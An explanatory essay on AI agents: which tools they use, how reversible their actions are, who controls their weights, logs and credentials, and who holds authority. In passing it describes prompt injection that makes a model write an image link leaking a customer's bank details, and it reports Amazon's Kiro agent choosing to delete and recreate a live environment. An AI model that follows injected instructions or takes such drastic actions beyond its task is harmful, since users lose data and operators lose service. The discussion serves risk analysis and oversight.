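Bengio himself now plans to build an agent from the predictor. He told Wiblin that the agent could choose actions by estimating how likely each one is to achieve the user's goal while also meeting a safety goal. He agreed that the world is demanding agents, which fits Gwern's prediction. LawZero, Bengio's non-profit, had raised about $35 million by then, but a model comparable to the leading ones would cost billions, so it is unknown whether the design works at that scale.

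### When text-only systems send data or lose their reader

Karnofsky would have let his tool use Google's programming interface to collect data, but a web search also sends information out. If the clerk pastes in a confidential contract and the model searches for the supplier's name together with the disputed amount, the search company receives both.

Loading a link can reveal even more, because web addresses can contain text and some chat windows load images automatically. If the model writes an image address that includes a customer's bank details, the clerk's browser sends those details to whoever runs the server, even if she never clicks. An attacker could use a prompt injection to make the model write such an address. Some links also trigger an action when they load, such as confirming an order, so a system that can open web pages may be able to do more than read them.

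A company can also remove the human reader without changing the model. A system administrator who commented on Karnofsky's original post called this a natural progression. The administrator first writes a program that answers a question and, once it does so reliably, lets it act with as little human input as possible.

The same could happen with the invoices. At first, the clerk approves every draft. After three months without a mistake, her manager sets the mail system to send each draft after 30 minutes unless she objects. Later, the company's banking software starts importing the payment instructions directly. The provider still supplies a model that only writes text, and may not know that anything has changed.

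### A test for text-only systems

It is more useful to ask whether someone with enough time and competence checks a system's output before it takes effect than whether the system only produces text. A clerk may be competent to check a payment but not have time to check sixty before the bank's deadline. If the output is a script, she could spend all afternoon on it and still miss a mistake because she lacks the competence to check it.

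The test is harder to apply when the text changes what someone believes, because the person who should check the text is also the person it influences. An independent source or a second reader would be a better safeguard.

It can also miss effects that build up across many people. Gwern notes that Google Maps controls no vehicles, yet so many drivers follow its directions that it changes traffic patterns and can make congestion worse. Each driver may be able to judge a route but not see the combined effect.

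A deployer can apply the test to a single system by asking what would happen if the clerk went on holiday. If the drafts would wait until she returned, a person still controls the payments, but if the suppliers would get their money anyway, the system is already taking actions.

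## Agents that take actions

An action-taking agent changes something outside itself through its own tool calls, without needing a person to act on its output. The invoice agent becomes one when the company connects it to the bank, but the ability to rename files would be enough. Because the category is so broad, it helps to look at which tools an agent has and what happens when it uses them wrongly.

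### Perception, reasoning and action

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held a workshop with about 140 experts, and in August 2025 its *Lessons Learned from the Consortium* proposed sorting tools by what they let a model do. *Perception* tools gather information, for example by searching a database. *Reasoning* tools, such as calculators, simulations and stored memory, help the model work something out. *Action* tools directly affect the agent's surroundings, for example by logging in to accounts, running code, making phone calls, moving a robotic arm or passing work to other agents.

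Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, combines this division with a second one. A *narrow-purpose* tool works in a constrained environment, such as one company's service, while a *general-purpose* tool opens up an unconstrained one, such as the whole web. Stein gives an example of each combination:

| | Perception | Reasoning | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow-purpose | Search for tickets on Ticketmaster | Reason through biomedical research questions | Send cryptocurrency through Coinbase |
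| General-purpose | Search the internet with DuckDuckGo | Check any website for accessibility problems | Operate a computer with mouse clicks |

General-purpose tools give an agent the widest range of actions. An agent that can click anywhere on a screen could both search for tickets and send cryptocurrency. An invoice agent with a payment function can only pay bills, but a browser logged in to the bank would also let it change the company's contact details or apply for a loan.

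The boundaries between categories are sometimes unclear. NIST counts memory as a reasoning tool and internet search as a perception tool, but a false note in memory can misdirect payments, and a search sends information out.

NIST also sorts agents by whether they have read-only, limited write or full write access, and by whether they work in a trusted or an untrusted environment. A research agent that only reads the open web has read-only access in an untrusted environment, while a coding agent in a company's own repository has full write access in a trusted one. The most dangerous combination is full write access in an untrusted environment, as when an agent controls a whole computer connected to the internet. As Stein explains, an agent is more likely to encounter a prompt injection on the open web, but it can carry out the injected instructions only if it has tools to act.

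### Stakes and reversibility

Two action tools of the same type can do very different amounts of harm. The *stakes* of an action are how much depends on getting it right. Its *reversibility* is whether someone can restore the earlier state, and how quickly and cheaply. Some participants in the NIST workshop suggested sorting tools by these properties, and by whether an action's effects linger or build up.

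Stakes and reversibility don't always go together. If the invoice agent files a bill in the wrong folder, the stakes are low and the clerk can move it back. A badly worded reminder to a supplier also has low stakes, but nobody can unsend it. Changing a supplier's account number in the ledger has much higher stakes, but is easy to reverse until the next payment goes out. A transfer of €100,000 to a fraudster has high stakes and may be impossible to reverse.

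Whether an action can be reversed also depends on timing and on other people. The company might be able to cancel a scheduled payment by itself, but once the money has arrived, it may need help from the recipient or the recipient's bank. With cryptocurrency, there is usually no bank that can help. Payments made with the same tool can therefore be reversible or irreversible, depending on how soon someone notices a mistake.

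Reversing an agent's action doesn't necessarily undo the damage. If an agent pays a supplier twice, the supplier may return the money the following week, but by then the company may have run short of cash and missed its payroll.

### What a reviewer is worth

Suppose the invoice agent handles 1,000 invoices a day and gets 0.5% of them wrong, which makes five errors. If it only drafts payments and a reviewer catches 80% of the errors, one wrong payment goes out. If it pays directly, all five go out. Suppose also that the company can't recover the money from 10% of wrong payments. The expected number of unrecoverable errors per day is then

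N × e × (1 − c) × u

where N is the number of invoices, e the error rate, c the share of errors the reviewer catches and u the share of wrong payments that are unrecoverable. With the reviewer, this gives 1,000 × 0.005 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.1, or one unrecoverable error every ten working days. Without the reviewer, c is zero and the result is 0.5, or one every two days.

Over a year of 250 working days, that is 25 unrecoverable errors with a reviewer and 125 without. If each error loses a whole €4,200 invoice, the reviewer saves the company €420,000 a year. But checking 1,000 drafts a day at two minutes each takes more than 33 hours, so the company would need at least four reviewers. It may prefer to have one person check only the largest payments, where mistakes cost most.

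All these numbers are illustrative, and the 80% is probably generous for people who check hundreds of drafts a day. The formula also gives only an average. Five errors a day is 100 in 20 working days, but all 100 could happen on one morning, for example because a large supplier has changed the layout of its invoices and the agent now reads the wrong line as the total. A reviewer would probably notice the pattern after a few drafts and stop the rest, but an agent that pays directly could make all 100 payments before anyone saw the first one.

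### A study of 177,436 tools

Agents often get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to other software. An MCP *server* is a small program that provides an agent with one or more tools. Developers publish many of these servers openly, so Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, could use them to study what people equip agents to do.

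Stein searched the code-sharing site GitHub for projects that mentioned "mcp server" and had at least one star, and added servers from a registry called Smithery. This produced 73,338 candidates. After removing duplicates, unstarred projects, entries that weren't servers and servers without clearly described tools, Stein was left with 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026. To estimate their popularity, Stein matched 3,854 of the servers to monthly download counts from NPM and PyPI, the main public libraries of JavaScript and Python packages.

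Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified the tools. To check the classifications, 14 people with master's degrees or PhDs in machine learning each labelled 100 tools or servers without seeing the model's answers. They agreed with the model 81% of the time on whether a tool was for perception, reasoning or action, and 78% of the time on a server's field of work. Six of them also judged whether servers were narrow or general-purpose, and agreed with the model 72% of the time. Some agreement happens by chance, especially with only two options. Fleiss' kappa, a statistic that corrects for this and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.7 for perception, reasoning and action but only 0.3 for narrow or general-purpose. The findings about general-purpose tools are therefore less reliable.

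Software development and other IT work accounted for 67% of the tools, and servers mainly for this work received 90% of downloads. Business management, finance and customer service came next, with 18% of the tools but only 5% of server downloads.

Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. On servers from registered companies, their share rose from 21% to 71%. Perception tools, which are for reading, made up 51% of the tools that developers had published and action tools only 36%, but the more popular servers offered action tools.

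Much of the rise came from tools that control a browser or a whole computer. General-purpose tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of these downloads were of tools that can act. By contrast, 95% of downloaded perception tools worked in constrained environments. So agents appear to be gaining the ability to act mainly where it is hardest to predict what they will encounter.

The total number of public tools also grew, from about 4,900 in January 2025 to 177,000 thirteen months later, by Stein's count. AI agents helped write many of the later ones. The share of new servers with signs of AI assistance in their first month rose from 6% to 62% over the same period.

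#### Stakes by occupation

To estimate the stakes, Stein matched each tool to an occupation in O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database. O\*NET surveys workers about how their decisions usually affect other people, or their employer's image, reputation or finances, and uses the answers to score each occupation from 0 to 100. Stein counted scores below 50 as low stakes, 50 to 75 as medium and above 75 as high.

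Most action tools supported medium-stakes occupations, such as computer systems administration, but finance had unusually many action tools for high-stakes jobs. The number of servers that could execute payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. A few servers supported other sensitive work, including medication management, tax filing and drone navigation.

These scores describe occupations, so they can be misleading about particular actions. One of Stein's examples of a low-stakes server lets an agent grade students in bulk, which could matter a great deal to a student who needs a certain grade. The scores can also overstate the stakes, because tools for high-stakes occupations typically help with less important parts of the job. For example, a medical tool might process images but not authorise prescriptions.

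#### What downloads leave out

Stein's data cover only public tools, so a payment tool that a bank builds for internal use wouldn't appear in them. Private tools may well include the most consequential ones.

Downloads also measure installations, not tool calls. A company could install a server once and use it a million times, or install it on a thousand temporary machines and hardly use it. The counts leave out tools that run remotely and may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. On Smithery, which records some actual use, IT tools had a share of about 80%, compared with 90% by downloads.

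Another problem is that Stein counts each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. If someone installs a server with nine action tools and one search tool but only ever searches, Stein still counts nine uses of action tools. A few servers also dominate the totals. The top 13 on NPM accounted for 79% of downloads, so misclassifying one very popular server could noticeably change the results.

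The shift towards action tools is probably real, since it is large and also appears among tools from registered companies. But the 65% does not measure how much of agents' behaviour consists of actions.

Even so, the method can give early warning of new uses. An unofficial tool for Google Calendar appeared on GitHub in December 2024, months before Anthropic and OpenAI added their own versions to their chatbots. Stein has worked with the Bank of England to track payment tools in the same way. The method will be less informative if general-purpose tools keep spreading, because researchers can't tell from downloads of a browser tool whether agents use it to read the news or to buy shares.

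### What agents do with their tools

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy included 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's public interface in late 2025 and early 2026. Claude estimated what each call did and how risky it was. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, a much smaller share than in Stein's download data.

Only 0.8% of the calls in the sample, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The percentage may make irreversible actions seem rarer than they are, because Anthropic counted each call separately. If an agent edits 200 files and then sends one email, only 0.5% of its calls are irreversible, even though the task included an action that can't be undone.

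Claude also rated each call's risk from 1 (no consequences if something goes wrong) to 10 (possible substantial harm). Calls that moved metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories averaged 4.8, and calls that retrieved patients' medical records averaged 4.4. Autonomous cryptocurrency trading averaged only 2.2, although Stein treats financial trading as high-stakes. This may be because Claude rated individual calls while Stein rated occupations. Anthropic also couldn't tell whether the trades were real or simulated, and it had no data on agents that run on other companies' models.

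### The efficacy matrix

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade a whole agent by its power to affect the world, which they call *efficacy*. The grade depends on how much the agent can change its environment and what type of environment it is.

In a *simulated* environment, such as a game of Go, everything happens within controlled boundaries, and the system can often be reset. In a *mediated* environment, the agent can affect the outside world only through people. In a *physical* environment, it can move or change tangible objects without a person in between.

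The agent's impact within that environment has four levels. An agent may only observe, or it may have a constrained impact, which is usually local and temporary. An intermediate impact is substantial and lasting, while a comprehensive impact approaches full control of the environment. The combinations give scores from E.0 to E.5:

| Environment | Only observes | Constrained impact | Intermediate impact | Comprehensive impact |
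|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

AlphaGo gets E.1 because it can only affect a game. ChatGPT-3.5 gets E.2 because it can influence people but can't act online. E.5 is for systems such as a fully autonomous humanoid robot or a controller of critical infrastructure.

The matrix has no proper place for direct digital action. When the invoice agent pays a supplier, real money moves, so the environment isn't simulated. No person has to carry out the payment, so it isn't mediated. The agent doesn't handle any tangible object, so the environment isn't physical either.

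This gap affects one of the four systems that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade. They give Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools E.3 because it acts "primarily" through a mediated environment but can also affect the world more directly through other software. The definition of a mediated environment rules out that second ability. They also contrast an AI financial adviser that recommends trades with one that executes trades worth millions. The first fits the mediated row, but no row covers the second.

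A row for direct digital environments would help, but its starting score would be hard to set. An agent that can only add calendar entries should probably score below one that influences a patient's choice of treatment. An agent that can empty a bank account should score well above both. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the matrix a starting point and suggest that later versions could account for speed, scale and reversibility. These properties would distinguish the calendar agent from the banking agent better than the type of environment does.

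### The Amazon cloud outage

An outage at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, in December 2025 shows how hard it can be to decide whether an agent caused a failure. According to the technology news site GeekWire, four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to a system. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

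In an unusually sharp published reply, Amazon blamed "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and not AI. The outage affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of the company's 39 regions. Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that by default Kiro asks for authorisation before taking any action, and that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected.

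The two accounts are mostly compatible. The broad permissions explain why the deletion was possible, but not why it was chosen. Amazon argues that any developer tool or manual change could have caused the same problem. An engineer with that role could have deleted the environment by hand, but might have looked for a less drastic repair first. It would help to know what the engineer asked Kiro to do and whether anyone saw the planned deletion. AWS wrote an internal report on the cause but never released it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

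Amazon and the Financial Times also disagree about a second incident. The Decoder reports that several employees told the newspaper about another outage involving a different Amazon coding assistant. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the dispute is partly about which division it happened in.

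Whatever the cause, the stakes in December were fairly low. The same action on a storage or database service could have done far more damage. The action was also only partly reversible, since Amazon restored the service but customers couldn't get back the hours they went without it. Amazon then made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which suggests it thought the previous checks on such changes were too weak, whether people or AI agents made them.

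Amazon had more problems in March 2026, when its shopping website suffered four high-severity incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that kept shoppers from checking out (Fortune, 2026). Internal documents linked a "trend of incidents" to changes made with generative AI, according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*. Amazon said that only one incident directly involved AI tools, and that the root cause was that an engineer acted on inaccurate AI advice, not that AI wrote faulty code.

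If Amazon's explanations are right, the AI in that incident affected the website only through a person. Yet it contributed to a failure in a week of serious outages, while the agent that changed a live system in December disrupted a minor service. How much harm a system can do therefore depends only partly on whether it acts directly. It may depend more on the importance of what the system can affect, directly or through someone else.

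### Driverless cars

Waymo's driverless car acts on the physical world, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate it E.4. Like the invoice agent, it has a narrow job, but people have much less time to correct its mistakes.

A car travelling at 50 km/h would cover about 28 metres while a remote supervisor took two seconds to approve a braking decision. A self-driving car therefore has to make most of its driving decisions alone, whereas a person can approve a bank transfer in advance. Waymo monitors its cars remotely, and a car can ask a person for help in unusual situations, but remote help works best when the car can safely wait for an answer.

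Whether a self-driving car can undo an action also changes from moment to moment, depending on what is around it. If it takes a wrong turn on an empty street, it can drive back and lose a few minutes, but the same steering movement beside a cyclist could cause a permanent injury. A list of the car's controls would not distinguish between the two cases.

Stopping is also less safe for a car than for most software. If the invoice agent finds something strange, it can usually stop and leave the bills until morning, at the cost of some late fees. A car that stops in a fast lane may cause a collision, so it needs to find a safe place to stop.

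## Where an agent runs and who controls it

The person using an agent may not have the power to stop it. A clerk who uses an agent to pay invoices might be able to pause it but not replace its model. The company that supplies the model could cut the agent off, but might not know which invoices the agent has paid. Several parties usually control different parts of an agent, so it is clearer to ask who controls each part.

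### Six questions about control

1. Who holds the model's weights?
2. Who runs the model?
3. Who writes the harness and the instructions?
4. Whose machine carries out the actions?
5. Whose credentials does the agent use?
6. Who keeps the logs and can stop the agent?

A model's *weights* are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy can keep using the model or modify it. They don't need to own the computers it runs on, since a company can download an open-weight model and run it on rented ones. The owner of those computers could then shut the model down, despite having had no part in making it.

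Whoever writes the harness sets the agent's tools and approval rules. The agent may be able to reach anything that the machine carrying out its actions can reach, including private files and other computers on the same network. Credentials give their owner a separate way to intervene. If the invoice agent misbehaves, the company can ask its bank to cancel the agent's login, which blocks its access to the bank even if nobody knows how to shut the agent down. Access to the logs determines who can work out afterwards what went wrong.

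Even a simple cloud agent can depend on many parties. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that summarises sensitive employee data for a company's compliance department. The company wrote the agent's code and adapted a model supplied by another firm. A third firm owns the computers, and outside services provide tools such as fraud scoring. To trust a summary, the company needs to know which model and tools produced it.

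### Five deployment configurations

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four deployment configurations: agents in an organisation's own cloud, agents embedded in a vendor's product, hybrid agents and fully local agents. Consumer agents hosted by their provider are a fifth. The table gives typical answers for each, although individual products differ.

| | Hosted consumer agent | Organisation's cloud agent | Agent in a vendor's product | Hybrid agent | Fully local agent |
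|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weights? | Provider | Provider | Vendor or its model provider | Provider | Operator, who has a copy |
| Who runs the model? | Provider | Provider | Vendor or its model provider | Provider | Operator |
| Who writes the harness and instructions? | Provider, with goals and rules from the user | Organisation, often on a purchased platform | Vendor, with some settings for the customer | Provider or open-source developers, with instructions from the user | Open-source developers or operator |
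| Whose machine carries out the actions? | Provider's | Organisation's own or rented servers | Vendor's or customer's cloud | User's or organisation's | Operator's |
| Whose credentials does it use? | User's | Organisation's | Customer's | User's or organisation's | Operator's |
| Who keeps the logs and can stop it? | Provider keeps most logs; user or provider can stop it | Provider logs model calls and organisation logs actions; either can stop it | Vendor keeps most logs; vendor or customer can stop it | Provider logs model calls and user's machine records actions; either can stop it | Operator only |

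OpenAI's Dots are hosted consumer agents. When they launched in September 2026, they ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model and each had its own cloud computer, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* explains that a user connects apps, sets goals and can pause the agent at any time. Meta's Muse, a rival personal agent, is probably also a hosted consumer agent.

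Different people can control the same product at home and at work. In eligible business workspaces, an administrator decides whether employees may use Dots. Since 18 November 2026, Dots have been on by default for large organisations, so a company may end up with hundreds of agents if its administrator does not opt out.

Anthropic's Claude Code is a hybrid agent. It can edit files and run commands from a terminal on a programmer's own computer, but the model that does its reasoning runs on Anthropic's servers. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people instruct through chat apps such as WhatsApp, can be hybrid or fully local. The user installs it on a computer and chooses a model. The agent is hybrid if the model is a commercial one on a remote server, but if it is an open-weight model on the same computer, the user runs every part of the agent.

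People often call an agent "local" when only its actions take place on the user's machine. If an OpenClaw user connects a remote model, that model's provider still receives whatever the agent passes to the model, which might include private email.

### What each party can change, revoke and investigate

Suppose an agent pays a fraudster three times over a weekend, and someone notices on Monday. Their options depend on where the agent runs and who controls it.

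The user of a hosted consumer agent can pause it, disconnect the bank and change the password. The provider can also change the model or the harness for every user at once, which would help if the same trick works on all of their agents. But the user depends on the provider for most of the evidence of what the agent did, because it acted on the provider's computer. Users can also accidentally destroy evidence by deleting their conversations and the agent's memories of them, which OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page says consumers can do at any time.

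An organisation with its own cloud agent has better records. Its systems log each tool call, including payments, while the model provider logs the requests that led to them. The organisation can rewrite the instructions, remove the payment tool or cancel the credential without asking anyone. It can't fix a flaw in the model itself, but it can switch to another model. If the provider fixes the flaw, the updated model may handle invoices differently from the one the organisation tested.

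Some providers let business customers turn off the logging of model inputs and outputs, as Bollinger and colleagues note. This protects confidential data but leaves the provider with few records to investigate. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing system is meant to let the company watch for risky activity while still discarding customers' data immediately, according to *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data* (Willing, 2026). The system was only in preview in August 2026.

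A model provider may also be unable to tell a customer's users apart. If a company's app has 10,000 users and one of them is planning a fraud, all the requests may arrive under the company's name. OpenAI's *safety best practices* recommend but don't require that companies send a scrambled code for each user, so that OpenAI can recognise repeated misuse by one person without learning who it is.

When an agent is part of a vendor's product, the customer sees only a filtered account of its own activity. The vendor can compare customers, so it might discover that the same fraudster has deceived agents at 40 companies. The customer can withdraw the access it gave the vendor but can't inspect the agent closely or correct it. The two therefore share the deployer's role, as the vendor sets the agent up and the customer gives it access to the money.

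Most of the evidence of a hybrid agent's actions is on the user's machine. The operating system can record which files the agent opened and which programs it started, and the agent can't easily alter these records even if it tampers with its own log. The provider has the text it received and the model's replies. An outside investigator can see much less. Someone monitoring the network could tell that the machine keeps contacting a provider such as Anthropic, but many ordinary programmers' machines do the same.

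If an agent is fully local, only its operator can change, stop or investigate it directly. A bank can still block the agent's account, and websites can refuse its requests. But no provider has logs to search or a user account to suspend, which is a serious problem if the operator is using the agent to commit fraud.

When an agent runs on rented computers, the cloud operator may also be able to read its data in memory or interfere with it while it runs. Bodea and colleagues built a prototype, Omega, that uses special processors to hide data from the cloud operator even while the agent is working on it. Omega also checks agents' actions against set policies and keeps a log that reveals tampering. In their tests, it performed about as well as an unprotected system. However, the operator can still stop the agent by switching off the machine.

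### How far open-weight models trail

A fully local agent needs an open-weight model. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed models in public rankings based on tests of coding, mathematics and knowledge, as Li, Gunawardena and Li note in *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026). But such rankings don't measure how well a model would do a company's own tasks, or what each completed task would cost.

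A company that wants to run an agent on its own premises may face a much larger gap, because the best open-weight models need a lot of memory. The weights alone take up roughly

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

At four bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters would need 500 GB of memory, plus more for the text it is processing. An ordinary laptop has far less.

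To measure what a small site can do with agents, Li and colleagues gave them engineering tasks such as repairing a simulated power converter. They ran most of the local tests on an NVIDIA DGX Spark, a compact AI computer with 128 GB of memory. Their main model, Flash-Next, has 176 billion parameters, and its compressed weights take up about 126 GB.

Speed depends mainly on how quickly the device can read the weights from memory:

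tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes of weights read per token

A *token* is a word or part of a word. The DGX Spark reads 273 GB per second, so if Flash-Next used all its weights for each token, it could produce only about two tokens per second. But it uses 6 billion of its weights at a time, or roughly 4.3 GB, which raises the limit to about 64 tokens per second. In two successful runs that the researchers examined closely, it produced 22 and 16 tokens per second.

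Flash-Next did well when it had an existing design to work from. It repaired 73% of defects and completed 75% of tasks that each covered one step in developing a design. Given only a specification, it built a working model in 2% of runs. Raising the limit on how much text it could generate increased this to 49%, and a larger model on two linked devices reached 90%. Cloud models passed between 84% and 100% of runs on most kinds of converter task they attempted.

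The local agents were also slow. One construction task took the local agent 80 minutes and the cloud agent three minutes. The graphics processor used about 49 watt-hours in that time, which would cost between one and two cents at €0.30 per kilowatt-hour. For a company, the greater cost would be an engineer waiting over an hour for a result that might be wrong.

These results come from one branch of engineering, and Li and colleagues warn against reading them as a ranking of models. But the results do show that models a few months apart on a leaderboard can perform very differently in practice on hardware that a small organisation can manage.

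### What local control gives and costs

Privacy is the most common reason to accept a weaker model. Export laws or customer contracts may forbid an engineering firm from sending some of its designs elsewhere. Some simulation software is also licensed for use at only one site. These firms may be unable to use a cloud agent, however good it is.

Local control also offers continuity. A provider can retire a model, change its terms or leave a market, and an agent that depends on it may then stop working. Dots, for instance, are unavailable to workspaces that keep their data in the United Arab Emirates. Someone with a copy of the weights can run the same model for years and test it knowing that no provider will replace it. They can also use it for lawful work that a provider's safeguards might block by mistake, such as analysing malicious software.

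But nobody outside can recall the model either. If researchers find that a certain phrase makes an open-weight model reveal passwords, its developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it. A provider could correct its hosted model for all customers in one day. Some operators would reject the correction because they want a model with fewer safeguards.

Local control gives users more to manage. In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 73,093 Reddit posts by people describing their own experience with OpenClaw, recording what each writer cared about and whether the agent had satisfied it. Writers were satisfied in 67.7% of posts about how well the agent did its task, 34.7% of posts about the money, time or effort it took, and 10.7% of posts about exposure to risk.

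People tend to post about risk when something has alarmed them, so the last figure doesn't mean that nine in ten users were harmed. The posts also cover both hybrid and fully local set-ups. But they unusually often discussed things the user has to arrange, such as what the agent is allowed to access, what it records and how much it costs to run. A hosted service makes many of these choices for its users, and an individual with no security training may make worse ones.

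Whether local control is safer therefore depends heavily on the operator. A hospital with its own security team could keep patients' records private and still monitor its agents closely. For someone who installs OpenClaw on the laptop they use for banking, a hosted agent with limited access would probably be safer. Local control appeals to criminals mainly because no outsider monitors the agent.

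### Platform agents and agent advocates

Some researchers worry more about whom an agent works for than about whether its provider can fix it. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) distinguishes platform agents from agent advocates. A *platform agent* serves the interests of the company it belongs to, which stands between users and the things they want, as Amazon does in shopping and Google in search. An *agent advocate* is under the user's control and serves only the user, much as a lawyer represents a client.

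A platform agent asked to find a cheap flight could favour an airline that pays the platform a commission, and the user might never learn that a cheaper flight existed. People can compare offers themselves on today's shopping sites, but an agent saves them time by doing the comparison for them.

Kapoor and colleagues expect platform agents to be worse than existing platforms in other ways. Advertisers today rely mostly on statistical guesses that fail for most individuals. An agent that has handled someone's email, purchases and calendar for years could predict which arguments would work on that person. Users would also find it hard to switch, since a new agent would have to learn everything about them again. And a company could use the agent's safeguards to enforce its own rules on everything its users do online.

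They think this is the likely outcome unless governments and developers intervene, because the platforms already have the users, data and money. Meta and OpenAI, two of the companies they had in mind, now offer the agents Muse and Dots, but this alone doesn't show that either agent puts its company's interests ahead of its users'.

The proposed remedies are public access to computing power and to capable models that platforms don't own, open technical standards, and competition rules that stop platforms from shutting out other companies' agents. Agents would carry credentials that link them to a responsible person or company. Independent clearinghouses would check transactions between agents for fraud and collusion, and help people who were cheated.

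*The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing an agent's work between the user's device and the cloud. Private information would stay on the device, and the agent would disclose only what a task requires. To rebook a missed flight, it could check the user's calendar locally and send the airline only the acceptable times. Two of the paper's authors work at Huawei, which sells devices that could run such agents. The paper also argues that a platform's own system can't reliably complete tasks across several companies' services. This is a weaker argument for user control than privacy, because Dots already work across the apps a user connects.

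The first argument for provider control is that it can limit misuse. An agent that served only its user would help a user who wanted to defraud pensioners. A provider can refuse such requests and look for similar attempts by other customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists blocking safeguards and monitoring among the company's methods. Providers can also employ security specialists, which few individuals could afford.

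Owning an agent doesn't guarantee that it will act in its owner's interest. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to make agents reliably follow their users' wishes. A prompt injection could make an agent on someone's own laptop follow a thief's instructions. A small company that builds agent advocates could also start taking commissions later. Earlier attempts to free people from large platforms have mostly failed, often because the platforms were more convenient.

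They reply that platform agents and agent advocates are two ends of a spectrum, and that developers should move as far towards advocates as safety allows. This seems right, partly because where an agent is hosted doesn't determine whose interests it serves. A hosted agent could have a legal duty to act in its user's interest, with auditors checking whether it steers people towards paying partners. An agent on the user's own computer could contain a model trained to favour one company's products. A provider that monitors an agent may be justified in blocking a fraud, but not in hiding a cheaper flight from the user.

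### Who has the final say

A similar dispute concerns businesses, where the deployer is an organisation with its own rules and legal duties. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) compares two views of who should decide whether an agent may take a consequential action. One gives the model provider special authority because it knows the model's abilities and dangers best. The other gives the final decision to the organisation that authorises the action and bears its consequences.

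Suppose an agent is about to send a confidential file to an outside law firm. The provider may be able to recognise that the file is sensitive, but it can't easily know whether the firm is an approved partner, whether the address is correct or whether a manager has agreed to this transfer. The deployer can find out all three. The same is true when an agent is about to change a live payment system, since the command looks the same to the provider whether it affects three test accounts or every customer.

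The provider is better placed than its customers to control deployment when the danger comes from the model's capabilities. If a new model can help people make biological weapons, its developer may be the first to know, while a company that uses it for invoices might never find out. TechSpot reported that OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns less than a day before it announced Dots. Leaving that decision to each customer would have been pointless, because one careless customer would have been enough to cause harm.

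Wang therefore recommends dividing authority so that providers decide whether to release a model and which dangerous uses to block, while deployers decide on particular business actions. Public guidance from the EU, the US, Singapore, Japan and Canada is roughly similar, though the EU puts more emphasis on providers than the others do.

The argument for deployers relies on the idea that whoever bears the consequences should decide, but deployers often don't bear all of them. If the invoice agent wrongly withholds a payment, the supplier may be the one who can't pay its staff. Wang also scores the two models on six criteria, and the deployer scores higher on all but one, the ability to see dangerous capabilities early. Several criteria, such as sensitivity to local context, cover things a deployer is almost bound to do better. The paper also promotes Wang's earlier scheme for recording and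 approving agents' actions.

Some cases will remain disputed even when the provider and deployer divide authority between them. A bank might ask an agent to break into its own test server, which is a normal way to find weaknesses. The bank, as deployer, has authorised the action, but the provider may take the request for a cyberattack and block it. Since the provider can't verify who owns the server, it has to either trust the bank's word or refuse some legitimate work.

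#### Keeping authority when the provider changes

A deployer's authority is of little use if it disappears when the company switches providers. *HGC* (Majid, 2026) describes how this could happen. A manager approves an order, the agent sends it, and the connection fails before the supplier's system replies. The company then replaces the agent. The new agent finds no confirmation and sends the order again, so the company may buy everything twice.

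Approvals can also change meaning when a company moves from one agent product to another. Clicking "approve" may permit a single command in one product and a whole category of commands for the rest of the session in another. If the company transfers only a record marked "approved", the new agent might treat permission for one command as permission for many.

Majid proposes that the organisation keep the authority and the records in a separate system, called the *host*. An agent from any provider would have to send its proposed actions to the host. For each action, the host would

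1. fix the exact details, such as the supplier, amount and address;
2. check whether the organisation's rules or a manager allow it;
3. record permission to send it once;
4. use up that permission immediately before sending; and
5. mark the result as unknown if no reply arrives, and hold back any action that might conflict with it.

The fourth step prevents the host from sending the same order again after a crash. But if the host crashes just before sending an order, that order might never go out. The design allows this because a missing order is usually easier to correct than a duplicate one. The design has no working version or measurements yet, and it can't control an agent that has its own password and a way around the host.

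### One organisation, a federation or the open internet

An agent that belongs to one user or company may also deal with agents that belong to others. Reid and colleagues sort these situations into three tiers by the minimum set of rules that all the interacting agents share.

| Tier | Who sets the rules | Basis for trust | The invoice agent's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation | It knows where every agent came from | It settles orders with the company's own purchasing agent |
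| Federated governance | Several organisations, under an agreed framework | The framework or a mediator vouches for participants | It deals with suppliers' agents in a shared marketplace |
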